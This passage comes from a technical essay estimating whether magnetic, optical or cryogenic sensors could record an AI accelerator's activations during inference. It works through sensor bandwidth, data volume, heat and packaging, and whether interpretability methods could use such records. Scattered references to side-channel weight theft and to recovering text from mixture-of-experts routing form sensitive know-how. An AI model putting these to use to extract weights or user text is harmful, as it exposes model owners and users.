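Replaying a prompt on a GPU could provide the repetition, but both the numbers and their timing would have to repeat. One pass through the example model with 8 billion weights takes at least 3.3 milliseconds, so keeping the runs aligned to within a nanosecond until the end requires timing that varies by less than 3 parts in 10 million. Small differences in when data arrive from memory could blur the result.

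Live inference has no such repetition, and a busy server batches requests from different users in changing combinations. An observer could instead average over many tokens, since the model performs nearly the same operations for each one. This would preserve the timing of the layers but remove the differences between one token's activations and the next, which a sensor could capture only with single-shot measurement.

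### What single-shot sensors can follow

Coils and current probes already record single events, and coils are fast enough for a GPU. Ashok and colleagues cite a near-field probe with a resolution of 60 micrometres and a bandwidth of up to 6 gigahertz, though it measures only one point at a time. They suggest using such a probe for speed alongside a diamond microscope for spatial detail. This would work best for repeated activity, because the microscope's map would still be an average over minutes.

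Shrinking the coils to 10 micrometres would leave too little signal. In the earlier example of a GPU that uses 500 watts for switching, the supply current is about 700 amps. If that current is spread evenly over a large GPU die of 814 square millimetres, each 10-micrometre square carries about 90 microamps. In the supply and return wires from the earlier example, 90 microamps would produce a field of about 0.6 microtesla at a height of 10 micrometres. Even if all of that field oscillated a billion times a second, a coil 10 micrometres wide would pick up only 0.3 microvolts, about a hundredth of the thermal noise in a standard circuit. Recovering the signal would take around 10,000 repetitions. Better electronics could lower the noise. A larger coil would pick up more signal, but it would combine signals from a larger area of the chip.

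Diamond sensors can also record single events, but much more slowly. Bathla and colleagues filmed their coils at 208 frames a second while the currents rose and fell like nerve signals over 300 milliseconds. The reconstructions were much less accurate than with steady currents. In the examples where few coils were active at once, the reconstructions' correlations with the measured fields ranged from 0.29 to 0.76.

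The fastest live imaging with diamond replaces the camera with a single light detector. In *High-Speed NV Ensemble Magnetic Field Imaging via Laser Raster Scanning*, Troise, Hansen and colleagues (2025) moved a laser spot 10 micrometres wide across the diamond, pixel by pixel. They kept the microwaves at a frequency where brightness changed most with the magnetic field. This avoids stepping through 400 frequencies, which takes the microscope of Fu and colleagues four seconds per image.

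The frame rate of a scanned image is

frames per second = 1 / (number of pixels × time per pixel)

Troise and colleagues recorded about 2,000 frames a second using 441 pixels and 1.2 microseconds per pixel. They could reach 20,000 using 121 pixels and 0.4 microseconds per pixel. They tested the slower setting on a wire carrying a 2-milliamp pulse that lasted 50 milliseconds. At the faster setting, the instrument would take about two frames of an area roughly a tenth of a millimetre wide during each layer of the example model. Scanning the whole die of an H200 in 10-micrometre steps, at 0.4 microseconds per step, would take more than three seconds per frame.

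An instrument can be much more sensitive if it measures only a narrow range of frequencies. *Quantum Diamond Microscope for Narrowband Magnetic Imaging* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports clear images, at a resolution of about 2 micrometres, of tiny coils carrying 6.6 microamps after 1.2 seconds of measurement and 26 nanoamps after an hour. But those currents alternated at a steady frequency of about 1 megahertz, and the microscope detected only a band about 30 kilohertz wide. The current in a processor's wires changes irregularly, which spreads its signal over a far wider band.

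### Eight petabytes a second

Suppose someone solved all these problems and placed a fast, sensitive sensor over every 10-micrometre square of an H200. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the H200's die as the GH100, which Nvidia uses in its Hopper generation. The die has an area of 814 square millimetres and contains 80 billion transistors (Nvidia, 2022).

The clock rate follows from Nvidia's performance figures. The server-module version of the H200 has 132 multiprocessors, each with 128 general-purpose arithmetic circuits. Each circuit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, and Nvidia rates the whole GPU at 67 trillion such operations a second. This implies a clock of

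67 × 10¹² / (132 × 128 × 2) = 1.98 × 10⁹ cycles a second

or 1.98 gigahertz. For the slower plug-in card, the same calculation gives 1.78 gigahertz, which matches the maximum clock that TechPowerUp lists.

The grid would have 8.14 million pixels, with an average of about 9,800 transistors in each. If every pixel produced one byte per nanosecond, the total would be

8.14 × 10⁶ pixels × 10⁹ bytes a second = 8.14 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second

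or about 8 petabytes a second. The H200's own memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second, about 1,700 times less. The recording would fill all 141 gigabytes of that memory in 17 microseconds. One token from the example model would take up 27 terabytes.

If the model passes a list of 4,096 two-byte numbers from each of its 32 layers to the next, a software copy of these activations takes 262 kilobytes per token. The physical record would be about 100 million times larger.

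Despite its size, the physical record would leave out most of what happens on the chip. Each one-nanosecond reading would mix two clock cycles. One byte can represent 256 levels, so if the highest level meant that all 9,800 transistors in a pixel had switched, each level would correspond to about 38 transistors. In the chip's fast memories, which typically use six transistors to store one bit, a pixel of average density would cover about 1,600 bits. Even a perfect sensor could not record all their values in one byte.

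Converting the sensor's signal into data would also take a lot of power. If each byte took a picojoule, the array would need 8 kilowatts for conversion alone, more than 11 times the H200's maximum of 700 watts.

### Ways to record less

A coarser grid reduces the data most simply. The table assumes one byte per nanosecond from every sensor.

| Sensor spacing | Sensors | Transistors per sensor | Data per second | Compared with the H200's memory bandwidth |
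|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 814 million | 98 | 814 petabytes | 170,000 times |
| 10 micrometres | 8.1 million | 9,800 | 8.1 petabytes | 1,700 times |
| 100 micrometres | 81,400 | 980,000 | 81 terabytes | 17 times |
| 1 millimetre | 814 | 98 million | 0.81 terabytes | 17% |
| One per multiprocessor | 132 | About 600 million | 0.13 terabytes | 3% |

One sensor per multiprocessor is similar to the array that *BarraCUDA* suggests for stealing weights. The sensors might show when each multiprocessor starts and finishes an operation, but each sensor would add together the signals of its multiprocessor's four tensor cores. Keeping the 10-micrometre grid and taking one reading per microsecond would also save data, producing 8 terabytes a second and about 100 readings for each layer of the example model. The record would show how activity moves across the die during a layer, but every reading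 would merge thousands of multiplications.

Compression depends on the signal being predictable, so lossless compression saves little if random noise dominates the readings. The field itself should compress better, because fine detail fades with distance from the chip and neighbouring pixels become similar. Liu and colleagues relied on this kind of smoothness to reconstruct simulated images from 25 points. The method would work better with the sensors further from the chip, but only because there would be less detail to record.

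The owner could also predict the signal and store only its differences from the measured signal. This might suit an inspector checking a declared calculation. But an accurate prediction would require the activations, so this method can't be used to discover them. The compression hardware would also have to sit next to the sensors to avoid sending the full 8 petabytes a second elsewhere.

With triggered capture, the array records only short intervals, for example when a chosen layer begins. A 1-microsecond recording from the 10-micrometre grid is 8 gigabytes. At one recording per token and 300 tokens a second, the average rate is 2.4 terabytes a second, half the H200's memory bandwidth. The array would miss 99.97% of the computation, and whoever set the trigger would have to know in advance which moments mattered.

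Triggering reduces the amount of data to transmit and keep, but it doesn't make the array easier to build. The sensors would still have to run at full speed during each recording and store the data until the array could send it out. One microsecond of readings takes up 1,000 bytes per pixel, which requires 48,000 transistors at six per bit. That is nearly five times as many as the GPU has beneath the pixel.

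The table below compares the types of sensor. "Yes" in the last column means that a sensor can record an event that happens once, not that it can read activations.

| Sensor | Finest detail | Speed or bandwidth | Single-shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe on the supply cable | Whole GPU | 34 hertz to 30 megahertz | Yes |
| Magnetic sensor on the computer's case | Whole graphics card | At least 1.5 kilohertz | Yes |
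| Near-field coil | About 60 micrometres | Up to about 6 gigahertz | Yes for strong signals; weights need thousands of traces or more |
| Distant antenna | Whole graphics card | Often a few megahertz around a clock frequency | Yes for the sequence of layers |
| Reflected radio signal | Whole chip | Depends on the receiver | Not shown; Awal and Rahman averaged 100 acquisitions |
| Diamond microscope, steady fields | About 1 to 10 micrometres | Seconds to minutes per image | No |
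| Diamond, live imaging | About 1 to 10 micrometres | 208 to 20,000 frames a second | Yes, over small areas |
| Diamond, tuned to one frequency | About 2 micrometres | Narrow bands, from about 1 megahertz to a few gigahertz | No; the signal must continue or repeat |
| Single NV centre | One point | About 0.9 gigahertz | No; about 10 million repetitions per point |
| Layer of light-emitting dots or rods | About 2 micrometres | About 1 kilohertz live; terahertz with repeated pulses | Only at about 1 millisecond, in strong fields |
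| Light-emitting dot on a tip | About 350 nanometres | 21 seconds per point | No |
| Single-molecule dot on a tip | Below 1 nanometre | Minutes to hours per image | No |
| Photon-emission imaging | About 1 micrometre with an ordinary lens | Timing to about 6 picoseconds | No |
| Laser voltage probing | 100 to 200 nanometres | Gigahertz, with averaging | No |
| Laser logic state imaging | 100 to 200 nanometres | One stored state per scan | Yes, but only with the clock stopped |
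| Electro-optic sampling | Depends on the crystal and its distance | Terahertz, with repeated pulses | No |
| Thermal camera | About 1 millimetre | Up to about 100 hertz | Yes |

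## Where would the sensors fit, given how the chip is packaged and cooled?

On a data-centre GPU, the cooler occupies the best place for a sensor. A thin diamond sensor could sit between the die and the cooler without overheating the chip, but the metal above it would block the laser light it needs. A laboratory could solve this with a cooler that lets light through. In a rack of working GPUs, small coils in the package or monitors inside the die are more plausible, and both would need the chipmaker's cooperation.

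### The layers around the die

A GPU die lies face down, so its transistors and wiring are on the underside. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes how TSMC, which makes Nvidia's largest chips, packages the die. Solder bumps 30 to 60 micrometres apart connect the die to an interposer, a thin slab of wiring that also carries the memory stacks beside the die. The interposer sits on a substrate, which makes the connections larger and farther apart to suit the circuit board.

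On top of the die, a heat-conducting film fills the gap between the die and a metal lid. Some packages replace the lid with a metal ring around the edge, which leaves the back of the die bare. A cold plate, a metal block with liquid flowing through it, presses down on the lid or the bare die.

Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU, has two large dies side by side, with 336 billion transistors in total, according to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis counts eight memory stacks next to them. Each die is close to the largest that a chip-printing machine can make in one exposure, about 830 square millimetres according to Hu and colleagues. In its datasheet, Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts per GPU for one version of the system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives a higher final rating of 2,300 watts.

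The table shows each GPU's power divided by the area of its compute dies. The figures for the two older GPUs use the maximum power that Nvidia lists.

| GPU | Power | Area of the compute dies | Average heat flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 700 watts | 814 mm² | 86 W/cm² |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 watts | About 1,660 mm² | 84 W/cm² |
| Rubin, datasheet | 1,800 watts | About 1,660 mm² | 108 W/cm² |
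| Rubin, press report | 2,300 watts | About 1,660 mm² | 139 W/cm² |

These averages are somewhat too high because the memory uses part of the power, but the heat is uneven. In simulations of a GPU with memory beside it, *Space-CIM* (2026) found a severe hotspot at the GPU core, which also warmed the memory stacks. Anything that slows heat leaving the die therefore puts the memory at risk too.

### What an extra layer costs

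Heat has to cross any sensor that sits between the die and the cold plate. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

ΔT = q × d / k

where q is the heat flux, d is the layer's thickness and k is its thermal conductivity. Rubin's 108 watts per square centimetre is 1.08 million watts per square metre. Typical conductivities then give these results:

| Material | k, in W/(m·K) | 10 micrometres | 100 micrometres | 100 micrometres over a 500 W/cm² hotspot |
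|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.03 | 360 °C | 3,600 °C | 17,000 °C |
| Glass | 1 | 11 °C | 108 °C | 500 °C |
| Silicon, when warm | 120 | 0.09 °C | 0.9 °C | 4 °C |
| Diamond | 2,000 | 0.005 °C | 0.05 °C | 0.25 °C |

The chip would shut down or burn out long before it reached the largest figures. The hotspot column is a worst case, since it ignores heat that spreads sideways.

Rubin's racks use coolant at 45 °C. If the die has to stay below 90 °C, the whole path from the transistors to the coolant can add only 45 °C. A tenth of a millimetre of glass in that path would add more than twice that, while the same thickness of diamond or silicon would add very little.

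The joints on either side of a diamond sensor would raise the chip's temperature more than the diamond would. Both sides need to be bonded, because even a 10-micrometre air gap would make the chip far too hot. A 5-micrometre layer of thermal paste with a conductivity of 3 W/m·K adds 1.8 °C, more than 30 times as much as the 100-micrometre diamond.

Chipmakers are trying to remove layers between the chip and its coolant, and a sensor there would add one. In a test described in TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect*, a package with a lid and thermal paste warmed by 0.064 °C per watt, compared with 0.055 °C when liquid cooled it directly. At 1,800 watts, that is a difference of about 16 °C. SemiWiki reports that TSMC has also bonded a silicon cooler with tiny liquid channels directly onto the back of a chip. The cooler covers the surface where an external sensor would go.

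### Metal between the sensor and the outside

A diamond microscope needs green light and microwaves going in and red light coming out. A cold plate stops all three. Metal also weakens the chip's own fields if the sensor sits above the plate. An alternating field shrinks by a factor of 2.7 over each skin depth,

δ = √(ρ / (πfμ₀))

where f is the frequency, ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity and μ₀ is the constant from the wire formula. For copper, δ is 2 micrometres at 1 gigahertz, 66 micrometres at 1 megahertz and 2 millimetres at 1 kilohertz. Through 3 millimetres of copper, about 1% of a 10-kilohertz field would survive, and essentially none of a 1-megahertz field. The 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example runs about 10,000 layers a second, so even the rhythm of its layers would be faint.

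Steady fields pass through copper, but distance blurs them. A sensor 5 millimetres above the wiring could not resolve detail finer than about 5 millimetres, so it could distinguish only five or six patches across a large die. The antennas that recorded graphics cards from a metre away avoided this problem because they could pick up emissions from the board and its cables, which stick out from under the cooler.

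Barry, Steinecker and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitive AC and DC Magnetometry with Nitrogen-Vacancy Center Ensembles in Diamond*, took care to keep metal away from their sensor, because conductive materials weaken magnetic fields that change thousands of times a second. They mounted the diamond on ceramic-filled plastic and held other parts in place with nylon and alumina. A GPU's cooler is mostly metal, so it is close to the worst thing to place next to such a sensor.

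### Drift and dimming on a hot die

NV centres survive far higher temperatures than a GPU reaches. Researchers measured and controlled them above 327 °C in *Measurement and Control of Single Nitrogen-Vacancy Center Spins above 600 K* (2012). But they work less well when warm. Barry and colleagues note that contrast, the amount the light dims at resonance, falls above about 27 °C.

The instrument also adds heat. Barry and colleagues used laser light averaging up to 4 watts, and their microwaves warmed the surroundings. They glued the diamond to a silicon carbide wafer 5 centimetres across to carry the heat away. Four watts is negligible beside a GPU's 1,800, but it falls on a small diamond and varies with the pulse sequence.

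A change in temperature can also be mistaken for a magnetic field. In *Temperature dependence of the nitrogen-vacancy magnetic resonance in diamond*, Acosta, Bauch and colleagues (2009) tested four diamonds between 7 and 57 °C and found that the resonance frequency D falls by 74.2 kilohertz per degree. A field of 2.65 microtesla shifts one resonance by the same amount. If a GPU warmed by 10 °C when a job started, an instrument following a single resonance would record a false field of about 26 microtesla, well above the 15 microtesla that Turner and colleagues measured over their chip.

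Most diamond microscopes follow both resonances, which corrects slow drifts, but Acosta and colleagues warn that faster changes are harder to correct. The instrument that Troise and colleagues used for live imaging can't correct drifts this way as it stands, because it gains its speed by keeping the microwaves at one frequency.

Temperature drift is probably manageable over very short times, but it matters much more over seconds or minutes. If a silicon die 0.7 millimetres thick suddenly received Rubin's full heat flux and lost none of it, its average temperature would rise by about 930 °C a second, or 0.09 °C in a tenth of a millisecond. In a diamond sensor, that much warming would look like a magnetic field change of 0.25 microtesla, far less than the 35 microtesla of noise estimated earlier for a measurement of that length.

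Some sensors measure magnetic field and temperature at once. *Wide-field Magnetic Field and Temperature Imaging using Nanoscale Quantum Sensors* (2019) describes a coating of tiny diamonds that images both at 100 to 1,000 frames a second. *Real-time Simultaneous Dual Sensing of Temperature and Magnetic Field using NV-based Nano-diamonds* (2024) reports noise of 0.4 °C and 3.5 microtesla for a one-second measurement. The same sensor's noise would be 100 times higher for a measurement lasting a tenth of a millisecond.

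Light-emitting quantum dots have a similar weakness. They usually give off less light when warm, because more of the absorbed energy turns into heat. Their colour also shifts, typically by around 0.1 nanometres per degree in common cadmium selenide dots. Warming by 20 °C would shift it by about 2 nanometres, as much as Kuo and colleagues got by applying a field of 40 million volts per metre to ordinary dots.

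### Sensors that work only when cold

A SQUID is a loop of superconductor with one or two weak points, and the voltage across it depends on the magnetic field through the loop. To remain superconducting, niobium has to stay below about 9 kelvin, and the ceramic superconductors in some SQUIDs below about 90 kelvin (−183 °C). Engineers have nonetheless used SQUIDs to find chip faults for decades. A reference list in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025) includes a 2000 article on the method.

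Those instruments keep the SQUID in a vacuum behind a window, with the chip outside. The vacuum insulates the sensor from the chip's heat, but it also prevents cooling from that side, so a GPU would have to lose all its heat some other way while the SQUID scanned it.

Quantum dots that sense charge must be kept cold for a different reason. An electron entering such a dot has to overcome the repulsion of the electrons already there, which takes an energy of about e²/C, where e is the electron's charge and C is the dot's capacitance. The sensor works only if this energy is much larger than the thermal energy k_BT, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Otherwise, electrons hop on and off the dot at random.

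For a dot with a capacitance of 20 attofarads (20 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads), e²/C is 8 millielectronvolts. Thermal energy is 0.3 millielectronvolts at 4 kelvin and 30 millielectronvolts at 80 °C. For e²/C to be ten times the thermal energy at 80 °C, the capacitance would have to be about half an attofarad, which requires a dot only a few nanometres across. Single molecules are that small, but the Jülich group still runs its molecular sensor at 5 kelvin.

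Putting a cold sensor beside a hot die is expensive even if they never touch. Two perfectly black surfaces the size of an H200 die, one at 80 °C and the other at 4 kelvin, would exchange about 0.7 watts by radiation alone. Removing heat at 4 kelvin and releasing it at room temperature takes at least

(300 − 4) / 4 = 74 watts of power per watt of heat

and real refrigerators need many times more. Reflective shields would cut the radiation, but they take up space between the sensor and the chip.

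Chilling the GPU along with the sensor is impractical. Even a perfect refrigerator would draw 133 kilowatts to keep one 1,800-watt GPU at the sensor's temperature, while Nvidia's documentation lists a power budget of 227 kilowatts for a whole rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Cryogenic sensors could map a chip that draws very little power, but not a running AI accelerator.

### Diamond that cools and senses

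Some servers already use diamond for cooling. In March 2026, Akash Systems announced diamond-cooled servers with AMD's MI350X GPUs, and the company says diamond removes heat five times faster than copper. StorageNewsletter describes the diamond as a new layer in the cooling stack that works alongside existing air or liquid cooling. *Widefield quantum microscopy with nitrogen-vacancy centers in diamond* (2021) notes that a single-crystal diamond touching a device acts as a heat sink. In principle, one piece of diamond could both cool the chip and serve as the sensor.

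Cooling and sensing call for different bonds, though. Barry and colleagues found that several glues, including epoxy, stressed their diamond enough to at least double the width of its resonances, which makes a field harder to measure. They switched to a soft silicone, but it conducts heat poorly (about 0.16 W/m·K), and 10 micrometres of it under a Rubin GPU would add nearly 70 °C. A combined cooler and sensor would need a bond that conducts heat well without straining the crystal, and a uniform crystal the size of the die. Most diamond microscopes use plates a few millimetres wide.

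Light could enter the diamond from the side. In Barry and colleagues' sensor, green laser light bounces around inside the diamond until it is absorbed. A thin metal track on the diamond's surface could supply the microwaves. With a cold plate on top, the red light could leave only through the edges, where light from all over the die would be mixed together, so the sensor would give one reading for the whole diamond instead of an image. Barry and colleagues' instrument also gives a single reading, and it is extremely sensitive, with noise of 0.46 picotesla after one second. Cutting the diamond into strips with separate detectors would recover some detail, but the cuts would stop heat from spreading across it.

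Thinning the die would bring the diamond closer to the wiring, but thinner silicon spreads less heat, so the bond to the diamond would have to be excellent everywhere.

### Coolers that light can pass through

Laboratories that examine working chips optically have dealt with part of this problem by cooling the back of the die through transparent diamond windows or with liquids that let infrared light through.

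Water would suit a diamond sensor because it transmits the green and red light the sensor uses. It could flow directly over the diamond, under a glass cover, so the heat wouldn't have to pass through the glass. TSMC has tested direct liquid cooling on packages of up to 2 kilowatts, so this kind of cooling could plausibly handle the heat. Bubbles and warm currents in the water would disturb the image. Infrared methods would need a different liquid for some wavelengths, because water absorbs strongly around 1,450 nanometres.

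Immersion cooling, which puts the electronics in a bath of insulating liquid, also removes the metal plate. TechSpot reports that TSMC has worked with partners on immersion systems for data centres. But if the liquid boils on the chip, the bubbles obstruct a camera's view.

A laboratory can also run the GPU slowly to reduce its heat, although leakage current would still produce some. At a tenth of Rubin's heat flux, 100 micrometres of glass would add 11 °C instead of 108 °C. A slower clock would also help the sensors keep up.

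None of this would fit easily in a production rack, where the GPUs sit in shallow trays with no room for a microscope above each one. EuQlid, the diamond-microscope start-up, says its instrument can map power flows in "functioning CPUs and GPUs", according to Tom's Hardware's *Quantum diamond scanner delivers non-invasive 3D imaging of semiconductors*. The announcement omits how much power those chips were using and how the company cooled them.

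### Room underneath

The interposer may be the best place for a permanent sensor. It faces the wiring side of the die, a few tens of micrometres away, and most of the heat leaves through the opposite side. It also has room for extra parts. Hu and colleagues embedded more than ten small silicon chips in the interposer of their test package, and TSMC's *CoWoS* page lists capacitors beneath the processor die as an option. A chip with coils or Hall sensors could perhaps be embedded in the same way. These sensors need no laser, and coils could follow fast signals.

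Sensors there would mostly map the power entering each part of the die, because the GPU's supply current is so large. At 0.7 volts, 1,800 watts corresponds to about 2,600 amps. Spread over 400,000 bumps, that is about 6 milliamps per bump, or roughly 90 times the current pulse of the single gate in the earlier example. Only the chipmaker could install the sensors, so they could not be added to GPUs already in use.

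Farther from the chip, sensors have less to detect because the package removes much of the signal. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier design in which capacitors in the interposer reduced the largest dip in supply voltage by 72%, which leaves a weaker signal for a sensor on the board. Designers are also moving voltage regulators into the space directly below the package, leaving less room for sensors. Even the rack's power cable is becoming less informative, because Rubin's power supplies store energy to smooth out swings in demand. Nvidia says this lowers 50-millisecond power peaks by about 20%. The smoothing could weaken the once-a-second rhythm that some proposed training detectors rely on.

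### Monitors inside the die

A sensor built into the die avoids the cooler and can sit right next to the circuit it measures. *Assembling Chips with Built-in Telemetry for AI Analysis* (Wong, 2025) describes a commercial version from proteanTecs. Chip designers can choose from more than a dozen kinds of small monitoring circuit, called Agents, and a network on the chip collects their readings. The Agents measure the chip's health to predict failures.

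Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs similarly include an engine that monitors thousands of parameters. Rubin's version can test the GPU while it runs, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), whereas the first generation's checks took a server offline for hours.

Even quantum sensors can be part of the device they measure. AIP's *Quantum sensor monitors the temperature inside a silicon carbide device* (2021) describes how Hoang and colleagues used defects in the device's own crystal to read its temperature while it ran. The method depends on light-emitting defects in silicon carbide, whereas GPUs are made of silicon.

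Built-in monitors lack the independence that made external sensors attractive to inspectors, though this matters less to a researcher who wants to understand a model. But a designer who can add circuits to the die could use them to copy the activations digitally, which would be far more exact than measuring the chip's magnetic fields.

### Stacked dies and backside power

Future packages may leave even less room for sensors. Today's AI accelerators typically have their memory around the GPU, as van Gerven (2025) explains in *Imec halves peak temperatures in 3D HBM-on-GPU AI chips*. The Belgian research institute imec has studied putting the memory on top instead. In its simulations, this heated the GPU to about 140 °C. A combination of changes, including slowing the GPU and cooling the package from both sides, brought the peak down to 70.8 °C, about the same as in current packages, according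 to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025). Cooling from both sides would also take up the space underneath the package.

Memory stacked on the GPU would separate it from a sensor on top. The memory's wiring would also block infrared light from the GPU, and its currents would add to the magnetic field. Stacking also concentrates the heat. *Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025) gives average heat fluxes of around 300 watts per square centimetre for stacked AI chips, with hotspots of 500 to 1,000. At 300, even 10 micrometres of glass would make the chip 30 °C hotter.

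Backside power delivery changes sensors' access to the chip. The manufacturer builds the transistors and data wires, then bonds that side to a blank silicon wafer for support. It grinds away nearly all the original silicon and adds the supply wires to the exposed back. In the package, the supply wires face the interposer and the support wafer faces the cooler.

Metal then blocks light from both sides, but the change partly helps magnetic sensors. The data wires would lie between the transistors and the cooler, so a sensor on the cooler side would no longer have the thick supply wires directly in front of it. But the support wafer is normally hundreds of micrometres thick, and someone would have to thin it before a sensor could get close enough to benefit. Heat from the transistors would also have to pass through the data wires and the insulation between them, which conducts heat far less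 well than silicon.

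## Would a physical record show what a model is thinking?

A physical record would probably not show what a model is thinking unless software supplied most of the missing information. Even with a perfect measurement of every circuit, a reader would need the server's logs to know which layer, token and user each value belonged to. In some models, the text determines which parts of the model run, so a much cruder record of which parts ran can reveal text. So far, researchers have shown this only with records made by software.

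### From a field map to a concept

Someone who starts with a map of the magnetic field over a GPU has to work out four things in turn:

1. which circuits switched;
2. what numbers those circuits were processing;
3. which activation each number was, meaning its layer, its token and its position in the list;
4. what concept the activations represent, such as a place name or an error in a piece of code.

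Working out which circuits produced the field is the inverse problem described earlier, which has no unique solution for a chip with more than a dozen layers of wiring.

A sensor that correctly counted every switch would still leave the numbers uncertain. Suppose a register holds zero, then receives an 8-bit number, and the sensor shows that four bits flipped. Seventy 8-bit numbers contain exactly four ones, so the register could hold any of them. For a 16-bit number with eight ones, there are 12,870 candidates. If all 16-bit values are equally likely, the count provides on average about 3 of the number's 16 bits of information.

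Researchers often get from activations to concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns from a large collection of activations. It approximates each list of activations as a sum of fixed patterns:

x ≈ Σₖ aₖdₖ

Here x is the list, dₖ is one of the patterns and aₖ is its strength. At any one time, the strength is zero for nearly all patterns. The patterns often correspond to ideas a person can recognise.

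This last stage can tolerate a lot of noise. Suppose x is a list of 4,096 numbers, and one pattern in it has a tenth of the list's length (the square root of the sum of the squares). Even if every reading had a random error as large as a typical activation, the pattern's strength would be about six times the error in measuring it, because errors across thousands of readings partly cancel. But each reading has to go in its correct place in the list, because shuffling the numbers would destroy the pattern even if every reading were perfect.

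### Numbers without names

Knowing which circuit produced a reading helps little in putting the readings in order, because the same tensor cores compute every layer. An H200 has 528 tensor cores, four in each multiprocessor. For each token, the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example outputs 4,096 activations from each of its 32 layers, or about 131,000 in total. Each tensor core therefore produces an average of about 250 of these activations per token, along with many intermediate results.

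Servers also mix their users' requests. Loading weights from memory is slow, so a GPU saves time by using each block of weights for many requests at once, as the software company Modular describes in its handbook. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how its server joins the tokens of unrelated requests into one long list, with a row for each token. The numbers in a row don't identify the user. Suppose three requests have 5, 900 and 40 tokens. The list has 945 rows, and row 700 is token 695 of the second request. If the server cuts long prompts into pieces of 512 tokens, the same token arrives in a later pass, as token 183 of the second piece.

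Large models add another complication. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking on eight GPUs, each with a slice of the weights. For part of each layer, every GPU computes only its own contribution to the result:

y = y₁ + y₂ + … + y₈

A sensor over one GPU would record y₁, which is not an activation until the GPUs exchange their contributions and add them up.

Goodfire's engineers had exact copies of the numbers and still had to save extra information with each batch so that another program could separate the requests and restore the order of the tokens. A physical record would need that information, and it would also need to show which multiprocessor computed each block of results. The server's log shows which tokens are in a batch, but the GPU's hardware assigns blocks to multiprocessors during the run. A programmer can add code that logs those assignments, but the physical record was supposed to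 work without depending on such software.

### A processor with every transistor recorded

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much a record of every transistor would explain if all the measurement problems were solved. It used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the simple processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had built the simulation by photographing the die of real chips and tracing the connections of 3,510 transistors. It gave the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor without any noise, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

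Jonas and Kording ran the start of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. Because engineers know exactly how this processor works, Jonas and Kording could check their answers.

One method was to disable each transistor in turn. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any of another 186 stopped only one game. Those 186 carry out simple functions such as addition and are not specific to *Donkey Kong* or any other game, so Jonas and Kording called the result "grossly misleading". They also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors tracked the brightness closely, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting it.

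The analysis most similar to an external sensor's recording averaged the switching over regions of the chip, giving most weight to transistors within about half a millimetre. The averages looked much like brain recordings, and different regions had their own rhythms. But these rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the chip. The researchers then tested which regions' activity helped to predict activity elsewhere. The test found some real connections, but in *Pitfall* it did not detect that the other registers were influenced by the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations.

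Finally, they summarised the activity of all the transistors with six components. Two of these matched clock signals, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The methods therefore found real structure but did not reveal how the processor is organised into a decoder that interprets instructions, registers that hold numbers and a unit that does arithmetic.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had already used a story about radios to discuss a similar problem. A biologist removes one transistor from each of a hundred radios and listens for a change. An engineer instead traces the circuit and learns enough to build another radio.

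Critics disagree about what Jonas and Kording lacked. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), they lacked a theory of which structures did what, not data. Jonas and Kording partly agree, since they say they could have searched for adders if they had known processors contain them.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster objects that *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* never tried controlled stimulation. An experimenter could set the inputs of one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with logic gates and small circuits, and eventually describe whole modules.

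Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, see a problem in disabling parts one at a time. They trained a tiny network to play *Space Invaders*. Removing one particular neuron with all its connections barely changed the score, yet cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. They then disabled many combinations of neurons and calculated

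contribution of neuron i = average of (score with i − score without i)

over random selections of the other neurons. By this measure, the same neuron was the most important in the network.

The proposals from Benster and from Fakhar and Hilgetag both require intervening in the system, which a passive sensor cannot do. A GPU's owner has advantages that Jonas and Kording gave up, including knowledge of the chip's design and control over the code, but is trying to understand the network rather than the chip.

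A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, suggests why this distinction matters. Engineers deliberately keep a processor's circuits independent of the programs that run on them, so a transistor's activity reveals little about a game the processor is running. Training adjusts a whole neural network to suit its task, which links its activations more closely to the text. Researchers have found many interpretable patterns in language models and changed the models' behaviour by adjusting those patterns. An essay on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread similarly compares a network's weights to a computer program and its architecture to the machine that runs it.

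Researchers would have to match the numbers in a record of a GPU's transistors to the model's activations before they could use them to study what the model is thinking. They would then study the numbers as they would a software copy of the activations, because their physical origin would no longer matter.

### Text from the choice of experts

Some records could reveal text without containing any activations. In mixture-of-experts models, a router in each layer picks a few sub-networks, called experts, for every token, and its choice depends on the text. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives readable labels to individual experts. In one layer of a small open model, for example, one expert's label is about legal citations and journal abbreviations, and another's is about biological and technical terms.

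Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much text someone could recover from the choices alone. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers that picks 4 of 32 experts in each layer. There are 35,960 ways to do this, so the choice in one layer carries at most

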